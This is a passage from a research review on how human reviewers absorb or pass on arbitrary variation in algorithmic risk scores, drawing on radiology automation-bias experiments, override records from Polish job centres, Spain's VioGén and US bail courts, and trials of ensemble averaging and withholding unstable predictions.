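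A risk score can also change how people act on their own estimate of risk. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, studied this with 2,140 Mechanical Turk workers. Half considered defendants awaiting trial, and half considered applicants for government home-improvement loans. In each setting, only some participants saw a risk score. A quarter estimated risks, and the rest decided whom to detain or whose loan to reject. They gave the two tasks to different people because asking for an estimate would itself have drawn attention to risk. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a stand-in for the risk that the decision-makers perceived.

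In the bail task, seeing a score made decisions more sensitive to perceived risk. The score lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points at 60%. The published coefficients imply that an increase in perceived risk from 40% to 50% would raise the chance of detention by about 15 points without a score and 21 points with one. In the loans task, seeing a score made participants more cautious at every level of risk. At a perceived risk of 30%, an applicant's chance of rejection was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it.

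An arbitrary score may therefore affect a bail decision in two ways, by changing the estimate of risk and by giving that estimate more weight. But the slope could look steeper even if nobody changed how they weighed risk. People who see the same score probably agree more closely about a defendant's risk, which makes the group average a better guide to what each decision-maker believed. Closer agreement would not explain the loan results, where estimates of risk fell by 14 points on average and rejections did not fall.

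Participants in the bail and loan experiment spent about 19 minutes on the whole task, including the instructions and 30 or 40 cases, and most had no professional experience of either decision. Green and Chen defend experiments with lay participants partly by arguing that judges are prone to many of the same biases. An older comparison of estate agents and business students supports them. When Northcraft and Neale (1987) varied the asking price of a house in a brochure, the agents' valuations differed by 41% of the gap between the two prices and the students' by 48%. But an asking price is some evidence of a house's value, even for an agent, so experiments with wrong advice are a harder test of expertise.

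### Specialists and novices given wrong advice

Most of these experiments come from radiology, where panels of senior readers or later records can establish the right answer. In Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale from normal to highly suspicious. They believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

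Accuracy fell sharply at every level of experience when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms with correct suggestions but only 19.8% with wrong ones. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. The three groups were almost equally accurate when suggestions were correct, so anyone who checked only those cases would have struggled to tell the groups apart.

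The experiment had no comparison without AI, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging noted. The fall of 60 points for inexperienced readers therefore combines the help they got from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. This is less of a drawback for studying arbitrary variation, because switching models also replaces one piece of advice with another. A bigger problem is that each radiologist read a given mammogram only once, so her results with right and wrong suggestions come from different images.

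Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, avoided that problem by writing two versions of every case. Twenty radiology residents in Türkiye read 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, each with a cancer risk estimate attributed to AI. In one version, the estimate agreed with the judgment of two specialists. In the other, it was deliberately wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points (median 41), and the accompanying interpretation was also wrong. For each case, half the residents saw one version and half saw the other. Of the experiments on expertise, this one comes closest to showing reviewers two scores for the same person.

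Residents in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was wrong. Residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7% and 89.3%. Accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of decisions that change, so at least 32% of the junior residents' decisions must have depended on which estimate they saw. When the AI rated cancers as low risk, the junior residents' accuracy on those cases fell from 92% to 48%.

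The residents' confidence in the estimates suggests that the seniors resisted the wrong ones because they noticed something was wrong, which the juniors mostly did not. On a scale from 1 to 5, senior residents gave the sound estimates a median confidence rating of 5 and the wrong ones a 1, while juniors gave them a 4 and a 3. With ten residents in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain. The residents also read written descriptions instead of images, which makes contradictions easier to spot.

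*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested radiologists on mistakes made by a commercial system. Nine radiologists in Munich read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's markings and once without. In ten scans the software had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. Readers with less than a year of neuroradiology experience were certain the feature was harmless in 19 of 30 readings without the markings, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Specialist neuroradiologists were certain in 19 readings both times.

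| Experiment and measure | Advice the reader saw | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct category | Right → wrong | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: correct next step | Right → wrong | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |
| Kim and colleagues: certain there is no aneurysm | None → false alarm | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

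The novices in Munich detected 69% of the real aneurysms without the same software and all of the real aneurysms with it. They face the same dilemma as the novice in the theoretical example, because relying on the score makes a novice more accurate but also more exposed to its arbitrary part.

Training people to use AI critically does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in 2025, of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each doctor received six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

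Doctors who were offered only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those offered some flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. That average includes three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If scores on those cases were unaffected, the flawed recommendations lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. The doctors were free to ignore the advice. The trial had no comparison group without the training course, so the training may have helped, but not enough to prevent the drop.

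### Why years of experience predict so little

The largest study in this group seems to contradict the rest. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed an experiment in which 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without seeing an AI system's probabilities. With AI, average error fell by 0.47 points on a 100-point scale among the half of radiologists who gained most, and rose by 0.36 points among the other half.

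Yu and colleagues then found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would gain, either alone or together. When the researchers used all three to divide radiologists into those expected to gain more and those expected to gain less, the two groups improved by almost the same amount, 0.07 and 0.09 points. The Maryland sentencing data had also shown no consistent benefit from familiarity with an offence.

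A direct measure of skill did no better, since radiologists who made larger errors without AI did not reliably gain more from it. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between unassisted errors and improvement with AI when they measured both on the same cases, but on all findings taken together the link was no longer significant when they used separate cases. Using the same cases makes weak readers appear to benefit, because a radiologist who happens to misjudge some cases when working alone will probably do better on them next time, with or without help.

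Despite these results, expertise may still affect how far people follow a wrong score. Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of advice that was mostly good. In the great majority of readings, the AI's error was below 20 points and its advice made radiologists slightly more accurate. In the few readings where it was off by more than 80 points, it added about 17 points to their error. A radiologist who always follows the AI may therefore have the same average error as a colleague who ignores it, because many small gains can offset a few large losses. Dratsch and colleagues looked only at whether readers made errors when the advice was wrong, so both studies can be right.

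The Yu results fit the theory of how reviewers weigh a score less well. If less accurate readers gave the AI more weight because they knew they needed it, they should have gained the most, as the novice does in the theoretical example. The radiologists showed no such pattern, which suggests that many did not weight the AI according to their own accuracy. If so, among qualified professionals, expertise protects against arbitrary scores less reliably than the formula implies.

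The groups also differ in what "experience" means. In Türkiye and Munich, the sharpest contrast was between trainees and people who had finished specialist training in the task. Yu and colleagues divided working radiologists at six years of experience. A hospital could reasonably conclude that a first-year resident should not be the only check on a score, but it has much less reason to think a radiologist with fifteen years' practice is a better check than one with five.

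### What reviewers have to answer for

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported Dratsch as saying that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help reduce automation bias, but neither his experiment nor the other radiology experiments described here varied accountability.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students worked on a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was usually right. The researchers told some students that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Others had to answer for something narrower, such as their response speed, or for nothing. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer of both errors that define automation bias: missing a problem because the aid raised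 no alarm, and following the aid when other instruments showed that it was wrong.

That result supports the distinction between accountability for the quality of a judgment and accountability for something else. But in the simulation, anyone could get a definite answer by checking the instruments. When two equally good models disagree about an applicant, a conscientious reviewer may check everything and find nothing that settles the disagreement. She might still absorb the difference by relying more on her own reading of the file.

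The radiologists in Munich described accountability working in the opposite direction. Two told Kim and colleagues that, because of possible legal consequences, they would feel compelled to follow up a finding marked by the AI even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. A third said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear about such a finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with the AI. Only a few people made these comments, and the specialists' recommendations did not become more intensive in the experiment. But the specialists knew that no patient would sue them over it. In practice, fear of blame could make an expert act on a marking that she would otherwise disregard, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

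Giving people the authority to correct an algorithm may do little by itself to catch its errors. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova gave 292 online participants a prediction task and let them choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Some had to accept the recommendation they chose, while others could adjust it. Participants chose the algorithm about two-thirds of the time, and the option to adjust raised that share by 7 percentage points. But those who could adjust were least likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate.

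Organisations that advertise human review may get a similar result. The promise of a reviewer makes the tool more acceptable, so it influences more decisions, but the reviewer chooses the wrong cases to correct. However, Sele and Chugunova's participants had little knowledge of their own to apply to the task and were not accountable to anyone for their corrections. A reviewer who must explain her decisions to colleagues could behave differently.

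### Limited time and candidates who look alike

Following a score saves effort, and most reviewers are busy. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues gave participants an AI prediction and 10 to 25 seconds to predict how each student would perform at school. With more time, participants were more likely to depart from wrong predictions. Rastogi and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, because adjusting away from a starting point takes effort and people with only a few seconds stop early. More time can help only if the reviewer knows something that points to a different answer.

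Reviewers may also use less time than they have. Kim and colleagues set no time limit, but the software cut average reading times by 28% among the least experienced readers and 23% among the most experienced. The specialists read faster without losing accuracy. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers looked less often and for less time at cancers the AI had failed to flag. The median reader detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. If reviewers spend less time on an applicant's file because its score is low, an arbitrary low score can prevent the reading that would have corrected it.

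Wilson and colleagues studied racial bias in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), but their experiment comes closest to the problem of choosing between defensible scores. In it, 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers matched the candidates' qualifications and signalled race through names and organisation memberships. Without recommendations, or with recommendations that favoured no group, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed them.

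Because the candidates were equally qualified, even a careful reviewer could not have shown that a recommended candidate was the wrong choice. Juan and Alice are in the same position when one of two equally accurate models favours Juan and the other favours Alice. A reviewer who can't separate two candidates has to break the tie somehow, and following a recommendation is an easy way to do it. In one respect, the experiment probably understates how hard it is to notice arbitrary variation. Its recommendations repeatedly favoured the same race, which a reviewer could have spotted, whereas equally good models may disagree about individuals without any such pattern.

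### From planted errors to arbitrary differences

A planted error contradicts something in the file. For example, the tumour's description suggests malignancy but the AI puts the risk at 20%, or the AI marks an ordinary loop in an artery as a bulge. When good models disagree about a borderline case, the file may fit either score. A reviewer who misses a contradiction of 41 points is therefore unlikely to notice that the score she was shown would have been 10 points higher under another model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check, and the arbitrary part of a score is very hard to check.

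This argument applies to reviewers' failure to detect a difference, not to the size of its effect on their decisions. A reviewer who gives the score little weight can absorb a difference without noticing it, and a 10-point change will change fewer decisions than a 41-point error. The junior residents who changed at least 32% of their decisions in response to gross errors would presumably have changed far fewer in response to a retrained model.

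When reviewers succeed in these experiments, the result generalises less well to disagreements between good models than when they fail. The senior residents resisted wrong estimates because they recognised them as wrong, but neither of two plausible estimates would have looked wrong to them. Their largest drop in choosing the right next step, from 88% to 80%, came in the intermediate cases, which are most like those on which good models disagree. The drop was only two decisions out of 25, so it could easily be chance. But the residents' performance on gross errors does not show that they would have absorbed a difference between estimates of 45% and 55%.

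The artificial conditions could bias the results either way. Wrong advice was unusually common, at 12 of 40 mammograms and about half of the residents' cases, which should have made alert readers more suspicious. A reviewer whose tool is nearly always right has less reason to check its advice. But a doctor may take more care with a real patient than with a written case, and she can order another test or ask a colleague. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice because the readers were responding to an invented system.

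These experiments also mostly study expertise, accountability and time pressure separately. The radiology studies varied expertise without changing what readers were accountable for, and Skitka and colleagues varied accountability among students. Accountability for accuracy might help specialists most, since they can find the evidence if they look, while novices may look hard and still not know the answer. Or it might make novices rely on the score because it is the safest thing to cite. Testing this would require an experiment that gives novices and specialists the same files, randomly assigns what they are accountable for, and shows them one of two scores from equally accurate models.

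## Override records and case reports from working systems

Organisations rarely vary their scores on purpose, but many count how often their reviewers override a recommendation. This override rate measures how often reviewer and tool disagree, whereas algorithmic sensitivity depends on what the reviewer would have done with a different recommendation. A low rate therefore does not prove that staff rubber-stamp the tool, nor does a high one prove that they keep it in check.

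### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two benefits offices each receive 100 recommendations and override five. Reviewers in the first office read every file, decide independently and agree with the tool 95 times. Reviewers in the second approve nearly every recommendation and examine only an occasional case. Both offices then switch to an equally accurate model that reverses 20 of the 100 recommendations. The first office's decisions stay the same, while about 20 of the second office's decisions change. For the people whose recommendations were reversed, algorithmic sensitivity is zero in the first office and close to 1 in the second.

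The switch does change the first office's override rate. Its reviewers now disagree with the tool about every reversed case on which they used to agree, so their overrides rise from five to between 15 and 25, depending on how many of the original five are among the 20. The second office still overrides about five. A single rate can't tell the two offices apart, but rates from before and after a change of model can. If a recommendation reverses and the decision stays the same, the reviewer must have gone against one of the two recommendations. Therefore

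share of decisions that change ≥ share of recommendations reversed − old override rate − new override rate.

In the second office, at least 20 − 5 − 5 = 10 decisions in every 100 must change. In the first, the formula allows for the possibility that none do. With real records, the calculation also assumes that the cases before and after the switch are alike.

### Low override rates in Poland and Spain

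From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three categories. The first was for people likely to find work quickly. The second was for people who needed more help, and it received most of the resources. The third was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres had little to offer them. The score used 24 pieces of information, eight from registration and the rest from an interview in which a clerk chose from fixed answers. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers, so two careful clerks could easily have recorded the same conversation differently.

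Clerks could refuse the category the computer proposed. They did so in just under 1% of cases, according to early statistics cited in *Poland*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions. Other estimates are higher but still below 4%. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they also feared repercussions from supervisors if anyone later questioned a decision. They had to give reasons only when they rejected the computer's proposal.

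The category also determined which kinds of help a person could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category and that job centres often treated the categories as barriers to particular kinds of assistance. By its figures, 33% of the unemployed were in the third category.

A change to the formula allows an estimate of how much arbitrariness reached final decisions. The labour ministry had set the cut-offs to put 60% of people in the second category and 20% in each of the others. In 2015 it adjusted the formula to aim for 70% and 15%. Internal ministry reports estimated that this would alter the categories of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people, although nothing about these people had changed. If clerks overrode 1% of proposals both before and after the adjustment, they can have absorbed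 at most two of every ten such changes, so at least eight in ten reached the final category. If they overrode 4%, at least two in ten did.

Even the higher figure could be wrong, because some clerks resisted by choosing the answers that would produce the category they wanted, and an override count doesn't include those cases. A national override rate also averages over local differences in practice. AlgorithmWatch found that in many job centres the computer effectively made the decision, while in others its proposal was one part of a broader assessment.

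Official criticism of the system mostly concerned matters other than whether clerks had reviewed the scores properly. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, for instance by making single mothers and disabled people more likely to be placed in the third category. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the government, rather than parliament, had specified which personal data it could use. The government then abolished the system.

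Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. Eticas had no access to the system and worked by reverse engineering, with help from a foundation that supports abused women. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the same 95% to a 2014 study, so both reports may rest on one old measurement.

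The protection a woman receives depends on her risk level. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on her from time to time, and at the highest they give her an alarm button. According to an account of the audit in the AI Incident Database, officers raise the risk level in 5% of cases, and less often when they feel overworked. This suggests that heavy workloads make officers rely more on the tool. The account also warns that without clear instructions on when to intervene, women may receive different scores depending on who files their case.

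These accounts describe officers raising scores but not lowering them. If officers only raise scores, they may correct an arbitrarily low score but will leave an arbitrarily high one in place. The 5% figure also understates how often officers intervene when they can, since nobody can raise a score already at the top level.

*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024) describes a killing that shows what is at stake when a risk score is too low. But a single case cannot show that the score was arbitrary without knowing whether an equally good formula would have rated the woman differently. It also cannot show that the score led the police to misjudge her risk, because they might have judged her to be safe without any tool. The Star reports that the Spanish government had not published comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused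 to let outsiders audit the algorithm, so outsiders could not make these comparisons.

Case reports also overrepresent failures. When an officer reads the file, ignores a misleading score and protects the woman, nothing happens that would interest a journalist or a court. A collection of scandals can show how a safeguard fails but not how often, because it leaves out the successes.

### High override rates in criminal courts

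Judges override far more often than Polish clerks or Spanish police officers. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk tools in criminal justice and cites three recent studies that all found frequent overrides. It concludes that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. In Virginia, for example, recommendations influenced sentences less over time.

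The evidence that recommendations have modest average effects on decisions is stronger than the evidence that decision-makers do not over-rely on them. In the Dane County bail trial, decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of the cases where the judge saw it. But the judge ordered release without a deposit in about three-quarters of cases with or without the printout, so many of those matches would have occurred anyway. The other 30% do not show that the recommendation had no influence, because a judge can override often and still be more likely to release someone when the tool recommends it.

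*Algorithms in Judges’ Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, studied sentencing in Broward County, Florida, by comparing more than 10,000 court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. After the change, judges confined people with low scores much less often than comparable people before it, and people with high scores much more often. An overall average would have hidden these opposite effects. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened because their scores differed. The study identified comparable people with a statistical model, so other changes in the county could account for part of the shift. If the result holds, a different score could have changed whether some of these people were confined.

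The most detailed record of overrides comes from bail hearings in a large mid-Atlantic city. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool rated each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and, separately, for the risk of arrest for a new crime. It recommended detaining defendants who scored 6 for new crime. The judges were trained in the scoring system and could override it for any reason. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

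The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, for an overall rate of 18%.

| System | Override rate | Out of | What the score or recommendation determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Just under 1% in early statistics; below 4% in other estimates | All proposed categories | Which help a person could apply for |
| VioGén, Spain | 5%, all increases in risk | All cases | The package of police protection |
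| Dane County bail | 30% | Cases in which the judge saw a recommendation | Nothing automatic |
| Mid-Atlantic city bail | 12% | Recommendations to release | Nothing automatic |
| Mid-Atlantic city bail | 54% | Recommendations to detain | Nothing automatic |

Even with so many overrides, the recommendation seems to have affected who was released. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the new-crime score rose from 5 to 6 and the recommendation changed from release to detain. The tool adds up points on a scale from 0 to 30 before converting them to the six levels, so a single point could move a defendant over this threshold. If defendants on either side were otherwise alike, an extra point that moved them over it would have denied release to about one in seven of them. The comparison has the same weakness as the one in Kentucky, because people with neighbouring checklist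 scores may differ in other ways.

### How to tell whether overrides are any good

A judge who detains more people than the tool recommends may simply be stricter. To separate strictness from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

effect of overriding = misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same number.

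Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16% of them commit misconduct. If the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have had a rate of 13%, her overrides raised misconduct by 3 percentage points. By this measure, overrides have no effect if a judge follows the algorithm's ranking of defendants but sets a different risk cutoff for release.

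Judges detained some of the algorithm's 80, so nobody knows what those people would have done if released. To estimate this, Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Each judge therefore saw similar defendants within any band of risk scores, and some judges released nearly all of them. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8% for all defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, and 14.7% for all defendants in the data. They repeated the calculation at other cut-offs to cover the range of the judges' release rates.

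On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of the average rate. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

Judges can do worse than chance if the people they detain are safer than the people they release, and the averages suggest that this happened. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Together, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. That estimate is very imprecise, since moving the 14.7% by one standard error in either direction gives a range of 3% to 15%. The share of judges who did worse than chance is also uncertain, with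 a 95% interval from roughly 42% to 97%. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much more secure, and it held under several other ways of extrapolating.

The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but a judge might reasonably care more about violence than about a missed court date. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the analysis with violent crime alone, and again with each offence weighted by its cost to society. With the cost weighting, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. This method would not work for university admissions, which have no comparable measure of success.

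Among the 54 judges with enough cases, performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise, so the differences between judges were not just luck. The usual signs of expertise (years of experience, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor) did not clearly identify the better judges, and neither did the frequency of overrides. The only significant predictor was previous work in law enforcement. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group.

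The more skilled judges reacted to the recommendation much as the others did, with release rates falling by almost the same amount at the cut-off. The theory of how reviewers weigh a score suggests that a more accurate judge should depend on it less, but this result is only weak evidence against the theory. Because the estimates for individual judges were imprecise, the researchers put a judge in the skilled group unless there was at least a 90% chance that she did worse than the algorithm, so the group probably includes many mediocre judges. Still, a court could not assume from this evidence that its best judges were the ones absorbing the arbitrariness in the scores.

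The skilled judges differed from the less skilled ones in their use of facts that the algorithm did not have. The less skilled judges were harsher on defendants with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the more skilled ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and less to demographic facts such as race.

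Whether overriding helps also depends on the quality of the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in Dane County, the follow-up analysis found the tool's recommendations were wrong more often than the judge's unaided decisions and were unnecessarily harsh. Overriding that tool could improve decisions, even if the same judge would have made them worse by overriding a better one.

### When overrides add arbitrariness of their own

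A judge who does worse than an algorithm is not necessarily deciding arbitrarily, because all 62 judges could have been making the same mistake. To show that overriding replaces the tool's arbitrariness with the reviewers' own, a study would need evidence that different judges, or the same judge at different times, decide similar cases differently.

In the mid-Atlantic records, Angelova and colleagues estimated that judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%, after adjusting for the time and shift of each hearing. Which judge a defendant saw depended on the rota, so chance alone could change the likelihood of release by up to 25 percentage points. The gap is between the most and least lenient judges and includes some statistical noise, but it is considerably larger than the 14-point drop at the tool's cut-off. If every judge had followed the tool's recommendation, the differences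 in strictness would have disappeared.

Individual judges were inconsistent too. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the information in the reports, then compared the judges' actual decisions with the model's predictions. The less skilled judges raised misconduct by 3.5 percentage points relative to the algorithm, but only about 1 point came from habits the model could predict, so they would have done better by following their usual pattern consistently. Some of the remaining 2.5 points may reflect a consistent response to facts missing from the reports rather than inconsistency.

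In the clearest example, some judges became less likely to release defendants after the arrest of an unrelated person. Police sometimes arrested someone for a homicide or another serious violent crime while that person was on pretrial release, and the case came before a judge who usually had not made the release decision. Over the next four shifts, the less skilled judges released other defendants 5.6 percentage points less often, while the more skilled judges showed no detectable change. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift, and the extra detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct among the people released.

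Angelova and colleagues note that in hiring, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who overrode recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. Banning overrides would prevent such losses, but it would also discard what the best reviewers know and carry everything arbitrary in the score into the decision. In the mid-Atlantic city, a ban would eliminate the gap between judges of up to 25 percentage points, but the drop in release rates at the cut-off would grow from 14 percentage points to 100, so a single point on the checklist would decide whether a defendant at the cut-off was released.

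## Trials of design features that change how much reviewers pass on

Instead of allowing or banning all overrides, an organisation can change the model behind the score, the way the screen presents it, the order in which the reviewer works, or the decisions she has to justify. Researchers have tested many such features, but most trials measured accuracy, bias or reliance on bad advice. Hardly any showed reviewers two defensible scores for the same person, so a feature's effect on arbitrary variation is usually inferred from its effect on something else.

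### Averaging models and withholding unstable scores

An organisation can leave reviewers less arbitrary variation to absorb by training several equally good models and showing their average, which cancels out errors that the models do not share. In the constructed university example, two models with independent errors differ by about 11 points on average, but two averages of ten such models differ by less than 4. The choice of models then moves the novice's assessment by about 3.5 points instead of 9. It moves the expert's assessment by about 2.5 points, compared with 2.3 before, because she rightly gives the more accurate average more weight. Averaging does not remove errors that the models share, and the organisation has to maintain ten models instead of one.

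A more accurate model can have a similar effect. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a small version of one network with a larger one, accuracy on eye scans rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of scans on which all fifty copies agreed rose by about 10 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate, and about 5% of cases still switched between unanimous and disputed. An upgrade can therefore change which patients receive an arbitrary prediction without reducing how many do.

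Even a vote among many models can come close to a coin toss. If 51 of 101 models predict that someone will reoffend and 50 predict that he will not, one retrained model could reverse the result. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, therefore gave their system the option of making no prediction. They trained 101 models, each on a random resample of the same records, and counted how many predicted each outcome for a given person. If the counts are B₀ and B₁, and B is their total, self-consistency is

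1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)].

In the main tests, the system made a prediction only if this figure was at least 0.75. With 101 models, this means at most 14 could differ from the majority prediction.

On a standard census dataset about income, single models were wrong about 17% of people. The combined system was wrong about 8% of the people it classified. The predictions it withheld were arbitrary, and close to 40% of them would also have been wrong.

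The drawback is that somebody else has to decide the remaining cases, and there can be many. With one type of model, almost half of the people in the COMPAS recidivism data fell below the threshold. In the income data, the system withheld predictions for men more often than for women, although Cooper and colleagues rarely found such differences elsewhere. They reduced the number of withheld predictions by averaging groups of models and then checking whether the averages agreed, but the error rate among the people classified rose from 8% to 14%.

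Withholding predictions also adds an arbitrary step, because the models determine who gets a human decision. Lockfisch and colleagues tested a rule that issued a prediction only when all the models, up to ten of them, agreed. Suppose each model has a 90% chance of giving a particular scan the same label. All ten will then agree about 35% of the time, so two hospitals with separate sets of ten would handle the scan differently about 45% of the time, one issuing a prediction and the other referring it to a doctor. In most of their tests, predictions issued under this rule were more stable than those of single models, but for breast ultrasound they were less stable with two of the four network designs.

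The rule missed some X-ray errors because every model made them. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes this as a general limit of consistency checks, since several models can agree on a wrong prediction. The paper also draws on earlier work that suggests a check that takes less computation. Predictions are more likely to stay the same from one model to another if they are far from the cut-off and don't change when the input changes slightly.

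### Sending the unstable cases to people

Cooper and colleagues and Lockfisch and colleagues both suggest letting people decide the cases on which models disagree, but neither group tested how people would decide them. This makes decisions less arbitrary only if people judge these cases more consistently than models do. But if an applicant's true merit lies exactly at a university's cut-off, equally good models will often disagree about her, and two experts who read her file independently will also reach opposite decisions half the time.

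Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared disagreement among models with disagreement among people, using 3,572 small photographs of faces. Up to ten people had labelled the emotion in each photograph, and eight models then did the same. People had disagreed on 1,376 (88%) of the 1,562 photographs on which the models disagreed, and on 1,195 (59%) of the 2,010 on which the models were unanimous.

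Singh and Pakrashi emphasise the 1,195 photographs because a system that refers only disputed cases would never show them to a person. The 1,376 that both models and people disagreed about are as much of a problem for such a system. If the models had referred every photograph they disagreed about, people would have been unanimous about only 186, or roughly one in eight. For the rest, the label could still have depended on who looked. These figures exaggerate human inconsistency, since one dissenter in ten counts as a disagreement and a blurry face offers much less to go on than a loan file. Still, they give no reason to assume that a case becomes easier when a person reviews it.

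*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the reverse arrangement, in which experts, or a model of their past judgments, decide the kinds of case on which experts are consistent, and an algorithm trained on outcomes decides the rest. This limits reviewer inconsistency but leaves the algorithm with the cases that experts find hardest. In the face photographs, models disagreed on 54% of the images that divided people and 19% of the others, so the algorithm would also get many of the cases on which models disagree. Experts can also be consistent because they share a prejudice.

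Referral makes most sense when the reviewer can obtain information the models lacked, for instance by ordering another scan or interviewing the applicant. If she has only the file the models used, her decision may be no less arbitrary than the one it replaces.

### Flags, recommendations and bands

An organisation that keeps showing scores can change how it presents them. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested the wording of algorithmic advice in an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about men in mental health emergencies. For each call, they chose between sending medical help and calling the police. For some participants, a language model's advice was worded as a recommendation to call the police,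 and for others it only flagged a risk of violence. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent, so the two messages meant much the same in practice.

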